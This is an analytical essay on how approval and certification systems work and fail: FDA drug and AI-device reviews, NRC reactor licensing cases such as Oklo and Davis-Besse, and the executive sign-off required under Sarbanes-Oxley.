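Before the large trials, the company usually meets FDA staff to discuss what to measure, how many patients to enrol and what to compare the drug with. For example, the agency might accept fewer deaths as proof of benefit, but not a better blood test result. The company can ignore this advice, but it may then spend years on a trial that the FDA will not accept. Like Calfee and Craswell's railway, the company can take more precautions in advance and see how they improve its chances.

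The finished application can run to 100,000 pages (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*). Staff take up to 60 days to check that it is complete, and then aim to decide within ten months, or six for drugs that may improve the treatment of a serious disease. Physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists examine the data and often rerun the company's analyses. Inspectors may visit factories and trial sites. The agency may ask a panel of outside experts to vote in public, but it does not have to follow the vote. The head of an FDA drug office normally makes the decision with the review team.

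The FDA refuses an application by sending a "complete response letter", which lists what is missing. The company can return with new data, so many refusals turn into delays or redesigns. Leonard Sacks and FDA colleagues reported in 2014 that, of 302 applications for new kinds of drug from 2000 to 2012, the agency approved half on the first attempt and 73.5% eventually. Of the 50 novel drugs that the FDA's drug centre approved in 2024, 37 succeeded in the first round, but that figure leaves out applications that were never approved.

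In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 refusal letters from recent years. Companies had previously controlled most of what the public learned about refusals. In 2015, Peter Lurie and colleagues, then at the FDA, compared 61 letters with the companies' announcements. They found that companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters, and that the releases for another 21% matched none of the agency's statements. The FDA may now have stopped publishing the letters, as Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

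Most unsuccessful drugs never reach the FDA's approval decision. Cohen and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the candidates that enter human trials fail to win approval. Many do not work, and some companies run out of money, so the figure does not measure how often companies screen out their own drugs. But without the approval requirement, companies would have had much less reason to run the trials that exposed the failures.

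### Eteplirsen: approval over the reviewers' objections

Senior FDA officials can overrule the people who examined the data. They did so in 2016 for eteplirsen, a drug from Sarepta Therapeutics for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which muscles waste away for lack of a protein called dystrophin. The main trial enrolled 12 boys, some of whom took a placebo for the first 24 weeks. After that, every boy took the drug, and Sarepta compared their walking with that recorded for untreated patients.

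An advisory panel voted 7 to 3, with 3 abstentions, that this was not substantial evidence of a benefit to patients. It also considered accelerated approval, a looser standard that the FDA can use for serious diseases. The company must show an effect on an indirect measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, and must run a further trial after approval. For eteplirsen the measure was dystrophin, and the panel voted 7 to 6 that the dystrophin data from the main trial were not enough either. After the vote, the FDA asked Sarepta for measurements from a later study. In 12 patients in that study, the average dystrophin level had risen from 0.16% of normal to 0.44% after 48 weeks.

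Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, decided to grant accelerated approval. She argued that the increase was real and that even a little dystrophin might help boys who had no other treatment. According to an internal board's report on the dispute, she also argued that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" to continue its research. Ellis Unger, who oversaw the review team's office, called the drug "a scientifically elegant placebo" and appealed to the commissioner, Robert Califf. Califf deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA approved the drug that September. Ronald Farkas, a leading critic on the review team, had left the agency shortly before.

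The European Medicines Agency refused eteplirsen in 2018. The FDA required Sarepta to submit the results of a further trial by 2021. Sarepta missed that deadline, but the drug remained on sale in the United States. Once patients were taking it, the burden of proof in practice shifted to anyone who wanted it withdrawn.

### Aducanumab: a change of criterion after the vote

The dispute over aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, followed a similar course. Biogen stopped two large, identical trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. After more data came in, one trial showed that patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit.

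In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the primary evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The agency's statistical reviewer also opposed approval. In June 2021 the FDA instead granted accelerated approval because the drug clears deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brain. Officials had told the panel that they were not using amyloid clearance as a basis for approval, so the advisers never voted on it.

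Three of the FDA's outside advisers resigned over the approval of aducanumab. One, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". The case for the senior officials' decision is somewhat stronger now, because two other drugs that clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed patients' decline in large trials. Those results make amyloid a more plausible measure of a drug's benefit, but they don't show that aducanumab helped anyone.

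Much of the restraint on aducanumab came after FDA approval, from Medicare, the public insurer that covers most Alzheimer's patients in the United States. In 2022 Medicare limited payment largely to patients in clinical trials, and few people took the drug. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would abandon aducanumab. By then, Congress had given the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval.

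For both drugs, senior officials won the argument under the "reasonably likely" standard, which is much easier to stretch than the requirement for controlled trials showing that patients do better. The FDA published the reviewers' objections, but this exposure did not hurt Woodcock's career. She was acting commissioner of the whole agency when it approved aducanumab.

### Approvals just before the deadline

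Companies have paid fees towards the cost of drug reviews since 1992, and in return the FDA promises to decide most applications by a target date. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, examined whether the deadlines also made decisions worse. It compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, counting how many later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box", the FDA's most serious warning.

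They first reported such problems for 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others. The FDA found errors in the data, and Carpenter conceded that the team had missed four or five black-box warnings but said the agency's own records had also left out many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the corrected figures as 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others, or about 13 drugs and 11 drugs. If both groups had had the same overall rate, the first would have had about 7, so the result depends on about six drugs.

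A larger problem is that difficult drugs may both take longer to review and cause more trouble later, whatever the deadline. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used more years of data and more measures of harm, and again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that these late approvals had more safety problems. They suggest that hurried officials cut short the final discussions about warnings and risk management. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis also contained errors and omitted obvious explanations. In their own analysis, the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so neither side was disinterested.

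Cohen and colleagues avoided part of the problem by studying approvals around dates with no legal meaning. The FDA made about 15% of its approvals in December, compared with 8% if they were spread evenly, and approvals also rose at the end of each month. Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reports of serious harm, though they did not appear more novel or complex than others. Cohen and colleagues think officials hurry to finish pending work, and hurry towards approval because anyone can count approvals immediately, while side effects may take years to appear. In the signing model, the benefit of approving is immediate and the blame is distant and uncertain. Their data do not measure what patients gained from earlier access, so they could not tell whether the rush did more harm than good.

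### Who signs for a priority voucher?

The Commissioner's National Priority Vouchers put far more time pressure on reviews. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, launched the programme in June 2025 to cut reviews to one or two months for selected drugs. A drug could qualify by serving one of five national priorities, including affordability and manufacturing in the United States, which have no bearing on whether a medicine is safe. Makary valued a voucher at $100 million or more, according to the Petrie-Flom Center. Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* that the White House repeatedly paired vouchers with companies' promises to cut prices.

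Accounts differ on who decides approvals. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* states that the legal standards are unchanged and that the usual product centre decides, after a discussion between reviewers and senior leaders. Current and former staff told Perrone that a committee of senior leaders voted on approvals and that reviewers had no vote. For one obesity pill, the agency agreed to shorten the usual 60-day completeness check to two weeks. One person involved said when reviewers pointed out gaps in the application, a senior official told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound.

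Two senior officials declined to sign these approvals. George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, declined because of doubts about the programme's legality, several people told Perrone. Sara Brenner, the principal deputy commissioner, also declined after looking into the legal implications. Congress had not authorised the programme, and a person who approves a drug can face investigations or lawsuits if the drug later proves dangerous. Fear of personal consequences deterred both officials, much as the signing model predicts. The programme continued because the deputy chief medical officer, who reported to the leader of the voting committee, took over the signing. An official's refusal to sign does little to restrain a project if its sponsors can find someone else to sign.

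Dan Troy, the agency's top lawyer under President George W. Bush, told Perrone that commissioners have broad legal discretion over how to organise reviews. Officials also delayed two drugs in the programme, partly over safety concerns, including a patient's death. Some of the programme's critics had themselves been willing to overrule reviewers. Woodcock said vouchers penalise review staff and probably every other application before the agency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan*. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported that Peter Stein, who had supported the approval of aducanumab as head of the FDA's new drugs office, called the one- to two-month timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers".

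Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA appears to have awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported that the agency has quietly shelved the programme after awarding 22 vouchers and approving 12 of the drugs (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). The health department says the pilot continues. According to Reuters, career scientists have resumed control of the timetables for the remaining drugs. On December 1, Gardner reported that one of the two officials who had declined to sign would run the agency (2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). The 12 approved drugs are too new for anyone to know whether the short reviews missed serious problems.

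### Medical devices and the 510(k) route

The FDA requires much less of most medical devices than of drugs. Under a 1976 law, the riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Most other devices that need a review go through the 510(k) process. The maker must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, meaning it has the same intended use and any new technology raises no different questions of safety. The older device may have entered the market through a similar comparison, so a long series of devices can reach the market with very little clinical testing.

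Nearly all authorised AI devices took this route, and many of them analyse medical scans. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that tabulated the FDA's list, counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on September 5, 2026.

| Route | What the maker must show | AI-enabled devices |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to an existing device | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo | Adequate safety and effectiveness for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device | 40 (2.5%) |
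| Premarket approval | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical data | 21 (1.3%) |

Recalls offer some evidence of what this lighter review misses. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found recalls for 60 of 950 AI devices. About 43% of the 182 recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Some devices had several recalls, so a few products may have a large effect on that figure. Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty.

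*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar but less certain pattern. Of 903 devices, companies had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other characteristics, the estimated one-year recall risk for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, but the ranges around these estimates were wide and overlapped. Recall rates differed more by whether the product included hardware. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1% of standalone software, so some of these recalls may have had nothing to do with AI. Low recall rates also don't prove that devices are safe, because someone has to notice a fault before a company can recall the product.

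No authorised device used generative AI as of September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The lack of an older device for comparison may be one obstacle. Developers can also avoid triggering FDA review by marketing a chatbot as a source of general information, so the absence of approvals is weak evidence of how many people use chatbots for medical advice.

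### When approval protects the maker

Approval can also protect a manufacturer from lawsuits, and the protection is greatest where the review is most demanding. The 1976 law forbids states to impose device safety requirements that differ from federal ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued over a failed pacemaker wire that reached the market through 510(k). The Supreme Court let the case proceed, reasoning that the FDA had checked the wire for equivalence and had not set requirements for its design. The Court noted that a 510(k) review took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval.

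*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst inside a patient's artery. This device had premarket approval, and the Court ruled 8 to 1 that the patient could not argue under state law that the design or label should have been safer. The FDA had already weighed those questions, and a jury's verdict would have imposed a requirement different from the FDA's. Patients can still sue a maker that departs from what the FDA approved.

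Protection from state lawsuits gives companies a reason to accept a strict review, but it also removes an outside check that might have caught the FDA's mistakes. An injured patient cannot use most state claims to show that the FDA was wrong to approve a device, even if later evidence suggests that it was. Makers of brand-name drugs have less protection, since the Supreme Court held in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that FDA approval of a label does not generally block a claim that the warnings were inadequate. The Petrie-Flom Center expects such claims over drugs that received vouchers, because patients could argue that a hurried review had missed the risk. Among AI devices, only the 21 with premarket approval clearly have *Riegel*'s protection.

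### The cost of delay

An approval requirement that keeps out bad products also delays good ones, and people who die waiting for a drug are harder to identify than people harmed by one. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making the remaining ones noticeably better. Pharmaceutical innovation also slowed in Britain over the same period, though less sharply, so the law probably explains only part of the decline. The FDA later found that almost a third of the older products did not work, which suggests that some of the drugs that never reached the market would not have worked either.

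Long reviews may also discourage useful research. The Mercatus Center, which generally favours lighter regulation, summarises a study of drugs approved between 1999 and 2005 in which companies were less likely to develop drugs for diseases where the FDA took longer to decide. This differs from companies screening out their own unsafe projects, because a slow review reduces the profit on good and bad drugs alike.

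The best evidence on the value of speed comes from the user-fee system that Carpenter criticised. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later left the market for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years. Even if Carpenter is right about decisions made near deadlines, faster review may have done more good than harm overall. But reviews sped up largely because the fees paid for more reviewers, and companies still had to supply controlled trials. Philipson's estimate therefore supports giving certifiers enough staff more than it supports asking developers for less evidence.

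## Nuclear reactor licensing in the United States

The law on nuclear reactors is as loosely worded as the law on drugs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and the regulations ask for "reasonable assurance" that a plant will provide it. Neither phrase specifies engineering requirements, such as how strong a pipe must be. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which applies these standards, has still refused licences, delayed nearly finished plants and shut down running ones. But in 2001 it prepared an order to shut down a reactor in Ohio, then let it keep running while a hole was forming in its lid.

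### When one agency promoted and licensed reactors

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and licensed nuclear power. In 1956 a group of companies applied to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit. The AEC's panel of safety experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC issued a construction permit anyway and at first kept the report secret. Congress responded in 1957 by giving the committee a permanent role in law and requiring its reports to be made public.

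Labour unions challenged Fermi 1's construction permit in court and lost. In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court let the AEC issue a construction permit on reasonable assurance that a reactor of that general type could run safely at the site. The definitive safety finding could wait until the company applied for an operating licence. Justice William Douglas objected that by then the company would have spent millions and momentum would favour it. Fermi 1 got its operating licence, and part of its fuel melted in 1966, though without a serious release of radiation.

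In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing the following January, while research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The NRC had no official duty to promote the industry, but it still had other reasons to accommodate it, since the President appoints the NRC's five commissioners and Congress controls its budget.

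### How "adequate protection" came to bind

Under the vague standard, the AEC and the NRC wrote rules that an engineer can check. One requires the emergency system to keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) if a reactor loses its cooling water. Each plant's licence adds its own limits, including a ban on certain leaks. A company that breaks such a rule needs an exemption, even if it argues that its plant is safe enough anyway.

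The NRC's engineers review each design and send the applicant questions until the answers satisfy them. In recent years the applicant has paid roughly $300 an hour for their time, though Congress has about halved the rate for advanced reactors. People who live nearby can ask for a hearing before a board of administrative judges, which can refuse a licence. Once the plant is running, NRC inspectors work there permanently, and the agency can close it. In 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

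A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what "adequate protection" requires, but may do so for improvements that go beyond it. The term has no precise definition, so the NRC largely decides which requirements a company can resist as too expensive.

### Oklo and other refusals

Denials are rare, and some are later reversed. In January 1984 a licensing board refused to let the newly built Byron plant in Illinois operate because it had no confidence in the contractors' quality checks. The owner inspected the work again and won approval later that year. In 2012 another board refused a licence for a new reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland because a French company owned the whole project, and the law forbids foreign ownership.

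The best-documented recent denial concerns Oklo, a California company that applied in March 2020 to build and run a very small reactor, Aurora, in Idaho. According to NRC's *Oklo Inc* (2022), the letter that refused the application, the staff noticed large gaps at the outset. They designed a special first step to fill the gaps, which they expected to take five months, rather than holding the application back until Oklo filled them, as they usually would.

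Oklo and the NRC staff never resolved what the worst credible accident at Aurora would be or which of its parts were essential to safety. Oklo asserted that the reactor needed no safety-grade equipment to control the chain reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material, but did not explain in enough detail how it reached that conclusion. In December 2020, Oklo asked the staff to pause the review. It sent two new reports in July 2021, which the staff found too conceptual to review. Oklo then sent revised versions, which the staff said contained no substantive new information. The NRC denied the application in January 2022 but left Oklo free to apply again.

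The NRC denied Oklo's application for its Aurora reactor because Oklo had to supply the safety evidence and didn't, just as a drug company is denied approval if it never runs the trials. The NRC never found that the reactor was unsafe.

Withdrawals are more common than denials but harder to interpret. In 1982 the NRC halted safety-related construction at the Zimmer plant in Ohio over poor quality control, and the owners converted the almost complete reactor into a coal plant. This was regulatory restraint, even though the NRC never refused the plant a licence. In the late 2000s, companies applied for licences for 28 reactors and eventually received them for 14. They withdrew or suspended many of the other applications as natural gas became cheap and electricity demand stagnated, which would have hurt the projects under any regulator.

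### Restraint through cost

Advocates of NRC reform often argue that the cost of meeting the agency's demands stops more reactors than its refusals do. NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million preparing the application for its small reactor design, the first of its kind to be certified. Companies that cannot raise that much never apply, so they don't appear in the NRC's statistics. Like a slow drug review, the expense deters good projects as well as bad ones.

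A licence has not been enough to get a plant built. Of the 14 reactors licensed from applications filed in the late 2000s, utilities have completed only the two at Vogtle in Georgia, which cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. NuScale's first customers cancelled their project in 2023, after the NRC had approved the design, because the expected price of its electricity had risen too far. In these cases, construction was a much larger expense than the review. It is harder to determine how much of the construction cost comes from NRC rules.

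A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues examined decades of American nuclear construction costs and found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings, the thick shells meant to hold in radiation after an accident. The study weakens the claim that regulation explains most of the expense, but doesn't settle the question, because strict rules can also increase the number of supervisors a site needs.

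The safety benefit of this spending is hard to measure because severe accidents are too rare to compare plants built under stricter and looser rules. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania destroyed a reactor and cost about $1 billion to clean up, so owners also benefit from rules that prevent meltdowns. But utilities that gave up on nuclear plants often burned coal instead, and air pollution from coal kills people every year. As with delayed drugs, these victims are harder to identify than those of an accident.

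One disputed rule requires operators to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. Like Calfee and Craswell's railway, an operator can always do a little more and may fear that an inspector will ask why it didn't, so the vague criterion plausibly makes operators too cautious. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), which favours faster licensing, wants the NRC to assess whether the rule is worth having. It also wants key offices to have enough staff, which could shorten reviews without lowering any standard.

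### Davis-Besse: the order that the NRC did not issue

Closing a licensed plant turned out to be much harder than refusing a new licence. The cooling water at Davis-Besse, on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie, contains boric acid, which can eat through steel if it leaks. In 2001 engineers at a similar plant found cracks in the nozzles, the tubes that pass through the reactor's lid. A badly cracked nozzle could shoot out and let the cooling water escape. That August the NRC asked operators of vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or justify waiting. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March.

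GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's audit office, reconstructs what the NRC did next. All six other reactors by the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. The plant's licence allowed no such leak, but NRC officials faced what GAO calls a "Catch-22". They believed they needed direct proof of a leak to close the plant for violating its licence, but they could get that proof only by closing the plant and inspecting it.

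The staff therefore drafted an order on the ground that a hazardous condition might exist. They had no guidance for such a decision, so they borrowed five safety principles from the guidance on changing a licence. In September they concluded that the plant failed four of them, and later that it probably failed the fifth. The order would have returned the burden of proof to FirstEnergy. According to an NRC memo on the planned order, the company would have to demonstrate reasonable assurance that the nozzles had no significant defects before it could restart the plant.

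At the end of November the NRC asked FirstEnergy whether it could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The company offered to run the reactor 7°F cooler, name an operator to start emergency cooling, and shut down by February 16. The NRC accepted within days. One NRC official described the measures to GAO as "window dressing". The staff did think the named operator would reduce the risk, but learned after the decision that this person would also have other duties.

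The NRC had also estimated the risk in numbers. It put the chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a serious loss of cooling water at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that such an accident would damage the reactor core at 1 in 370. Together these give

1/50 × 1/370 = 1/18,500 per year.

Under the borrowed guidance, the NRC would generally reject any change that added a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year or more. The estimate was more than five times that limit. For the seven extra weeks alone, the NRC calculated a risk of about 1 in 200,000, ten times the acceptable level suggested in its guidance on relaxing plant limits. Officials told GAO that the situation was temporary and that they had tolerated much higher risks at other plants. The limits were precise, but officials were not obliged to follow them in this decision.

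After the shutdown, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity through the lid's six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. The NRC's risk estimate had left out corrosion, although inspectors had seen rust and acid deposits on the lid in 2000. They had not recognised what these meant, and the agency rated FirstEnergy a "good performer".

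The NRC's Inspector General concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman rejected this on behalf of all the commissioners (Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*). He replied that the expert staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern about the nozzles, that the cracks proved to be within the range they had predicted, and that it was unfair to judge the staff by corrosion they did not know about. He was right about the cracks, but less convincing on why officials relied on the company's account of a lid that nobody had recently examined in full. GAO could not tell whether money had influenced the decision, because the NRC kept no record of key meetings and took a year to send its written assessment.

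FirstEnergy's account was also false. According to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the company sent five letters arguing that past inspections were good enough for the plant to keep running. It admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. It paid $28 million in a settlement, on top of a $5.45 million NRC fine, the largest the agency had ever proposed. David Geisen, a former employee, received four months of home confinement and three years of probation (Department of Justice, *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying*, 2008). Juries convicted another employee and acquitted a contractor.

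Prosecutors charged the people who had supplied the evidence. The officials who had accepted it faced public criticism, but their commissioners defended them. For FirstEnergy, the fines mattered less than the two-year outage, which cost $600 million according to ISHN's *NRC seeks $5.45 million fine*. Because the reactor was already off, FirstEnergy had to convince the NRC that it was safe to restart. The NRC approved the restart in March 2004, after the company had made repairs and the agency had examined how seriously FirstEnergy's managers took safety.

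Missing information stopped Oklo's reactor, but it kept Davis-Besse running, much as it kept eteplirsen on sale.

### Executive Order 14300

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to speed up licensing. The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) says that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, and blames the NRC for how few have followed. That comparison exaggerates the NRC's influence, because growth in electricity demand slowed sharply in the 1970s and utilities were already cancelling reactor orders before Three Mile Island.

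The order requires a final decision within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor. Mondaq's *Reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* explains that the NRC may pause the deadline only when the applicant is at fault, so it could still reject an application from a company that withholds information. Caps on hourly fees enforce the deadlines. The order's supporters had complained that the NRC earned more by taking longer. Under a cap, a slow review costs the agency money, even if the delay comes from a difficult safety question.

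According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the new rules should balance safety concerns against nuclear energy's benefits for the economy and national security. An executive order cannot change the Atomic Energy Act, and the 1987 court ruling still bars the NRC from considering cost when it decides what protection is adequate. But the NRC could respond to pressure by deciding that less protection is adequate, and because the term "adequate protection" is vague, that decision would be hard to challenge.

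Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists argue that the order undermines the independence Congress gave the commission in 1974. Trump also dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025. In the signing model, his dismissal raises the personal benefit of approval, because a commissioner who refuses a favoured project may now expect to lose the job.

The NRC has since made its procedures faster without formally lowering its licensing standards:

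- Contested hearings used to take years and now have a target of about one year, or six months for the simplest cases. They begin while the staff are still reviewing the design, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).
- Applicants may reuse analyses and test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the Pentagon authorised. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that they must still show that they comply with NRC rules and identify any differences that could affect safety.
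- The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes.

The change narrows what triggers the committee's review, but the wording is vague. The committee's chairman supports it, and experts may well waste time on routine designs. But the AEC suppressed a warning from this same committee in 1956, and the committee's value depends partly on its freedom to examine matters that others consider settled. Larger changes may follow, since the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing in the summer of 2026 (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

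### Results so far

The NRC is meeting its new deadlines. In September 2026 it approved construction of a small reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee after 14 months, four months ahead of schedule (Newsroom America, *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor*, 2026). In November it issued a permit for four reactors at Long Mott in Texas on an 18-month schedule, its third construction permit for an advanced reactor that year (Newsroom America, *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years*, 2026).

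Supporters can fairly say that earlier reviews contained avoidable delay. Clinch River had a head start because the NRC had approved the site in 2019, but Long Mott's design included several features that the agency had never approved. It is not yet known whether the faster reviews missed anything in either case, and researchers have struggled to settle that question even for the FDA's deadlines. Both projects also need a separate operating licence before they can load fuel, so the NRC has yet to make the kind of definitive safety finding that the Supreme Court allowed the AEC to postpone in 1961.

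A permit also does not guarantee that a plant will be built. Dow said it had not made a final decision to build Long Mott, which would supply its chemical works, according to *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* (August, 2026).

Other reactors have started up without an NRC licence. Trump told Energy Secretary Chris Wright to have three small advanced reactors reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026 (Patteson, 2026, *Nuclear developers hit Trump's July 4 deadline*). Four did so under the Energy Department's own authorisation, the last on July 4, according to World Nuclear News (2026, *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline*). The department now both promotes and certifies these reactors, as the AEC once did. In 2025 it accepted Oklo into the programme, three years after the NRC turned down the company's Aurora reactor. Wright sat on Oklo's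 board before he took office.

These are test reactors, and a small experiment does not need every safeguard of a commercial plant. The tests may also provide the kind of evidence that Oklo lacked in 2022, depending on how far each reactor has run. The Department of Energy (2026) reports that the fourth, built by Aalo Atomics, reached criticality at zero power, which means that it produced almost no heat. That confirms the physics of its core but provides little evidence about whether the reactor could cool itself in an accident. The NRC would still need other evidence of that before licensing a commercial version.

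## What a personal signature changes: company accounts and the Challenger launch

Fear of being held responsible deterred two senior FDA officials from signing voucher approvals. In 2002 Congress tried to create a similar fear among company executives. Enron, WorldCom and other large companies had collapsed after publishing false accounts, and several of their chiefs said they had not known what their accountants were doing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act now requires the chief executive and the finance chief of companies with publicly traded shares in the United States to sign for the accounts. Auditors and regulators already checked those accounts, so the act comes closer than most rules to adding a signature to existing checks. But it also tightened auditing, so the signature's effect is hard to isolate.

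### What the executives certify

Under section 302 of the act, both executives certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed it and that, as far as they know, it contains no false statement of a material fact and no misleading omission. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Informed people can disagree about whether a fact is material, but detailed accounting rules settle most of what a profit figure may include.

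The qualifier "based on the officer's knowledge", quoted in Compliance Week, protects an honest executive whose staff lied. On its own, it would also protect an executive who avoided finding out. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, implemented section 302 through a rule called *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*. The rule makes the signers responsible for the company's internal controls, the checks meant to catch errors and fraud. They must also report significant weaknesses in those controls, and any fraud by managers, however small, to the auditors and the board's audit committee, as LaPlume explains in *Summary of SEC Final Rules on CEO/CFO Certifications of Disclosure*. An executive who arranges not to hear bad news therefore risks also signing a false statement about the controls.

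Under Section 906, as codified in the U.S. Code, an executive who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the requirements faces criminal penalties of up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison. The maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years for doing so "willfully". Both offences require knowledge, so an executive who carelessly signs a false report commits neither. In the signing model, these penalties greatly increase the signer's loss, but the chance of suffering it still depends on what a prosecutor can prove the signer knew.

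The chief executive of a large company cannot personally check its accounts. Many therefore ask division heads and accountants to sign their own certificates, which pass up the hierarchy before the two executives sign. Lawyers encouraged such procedures. FindLaw advised that executives should sign at the end of a process that is, among other things, careful and "demonstrable". Having to sign can make a division head check the figures more carefully, and it gives an uneasy accountant an occasion to object. The chief executive can also show the certificates to a jury as a reason for having believed the accounts.

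### Share prices and reporting after 2002

A month before the act passed, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 688 large firms to certify their past accounts by August 14, 2002. If investors had learned anything new from the signatures, shares in the firms that certified should have risen, and shares in those that missed the deadline should have fallen. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found neither effect. Haslem's explanation, in a Florida State University announcement (2007), was that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

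*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reaches a different conclusion about the same order. It reports that shares in certifying firms rose on average by more than market movements would predict. Among 42 bank holding companies, the average gain on the day of certification was 0.3% to 0.6%, and it came mainly from those that certified early. Gains tended to be larger at banks whose assets outsiders find hard to value. A signature may therefore give investors useful information where they know least, although the gains were small and easy to misread because the stock market was turbulent that summer.

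Share prices show whether investors learned something, but they don't show whether executives behaved differently. Also, the SEC's order concerned accounts the companies had already published, so it could do little to make anyone prepare them more carefully.

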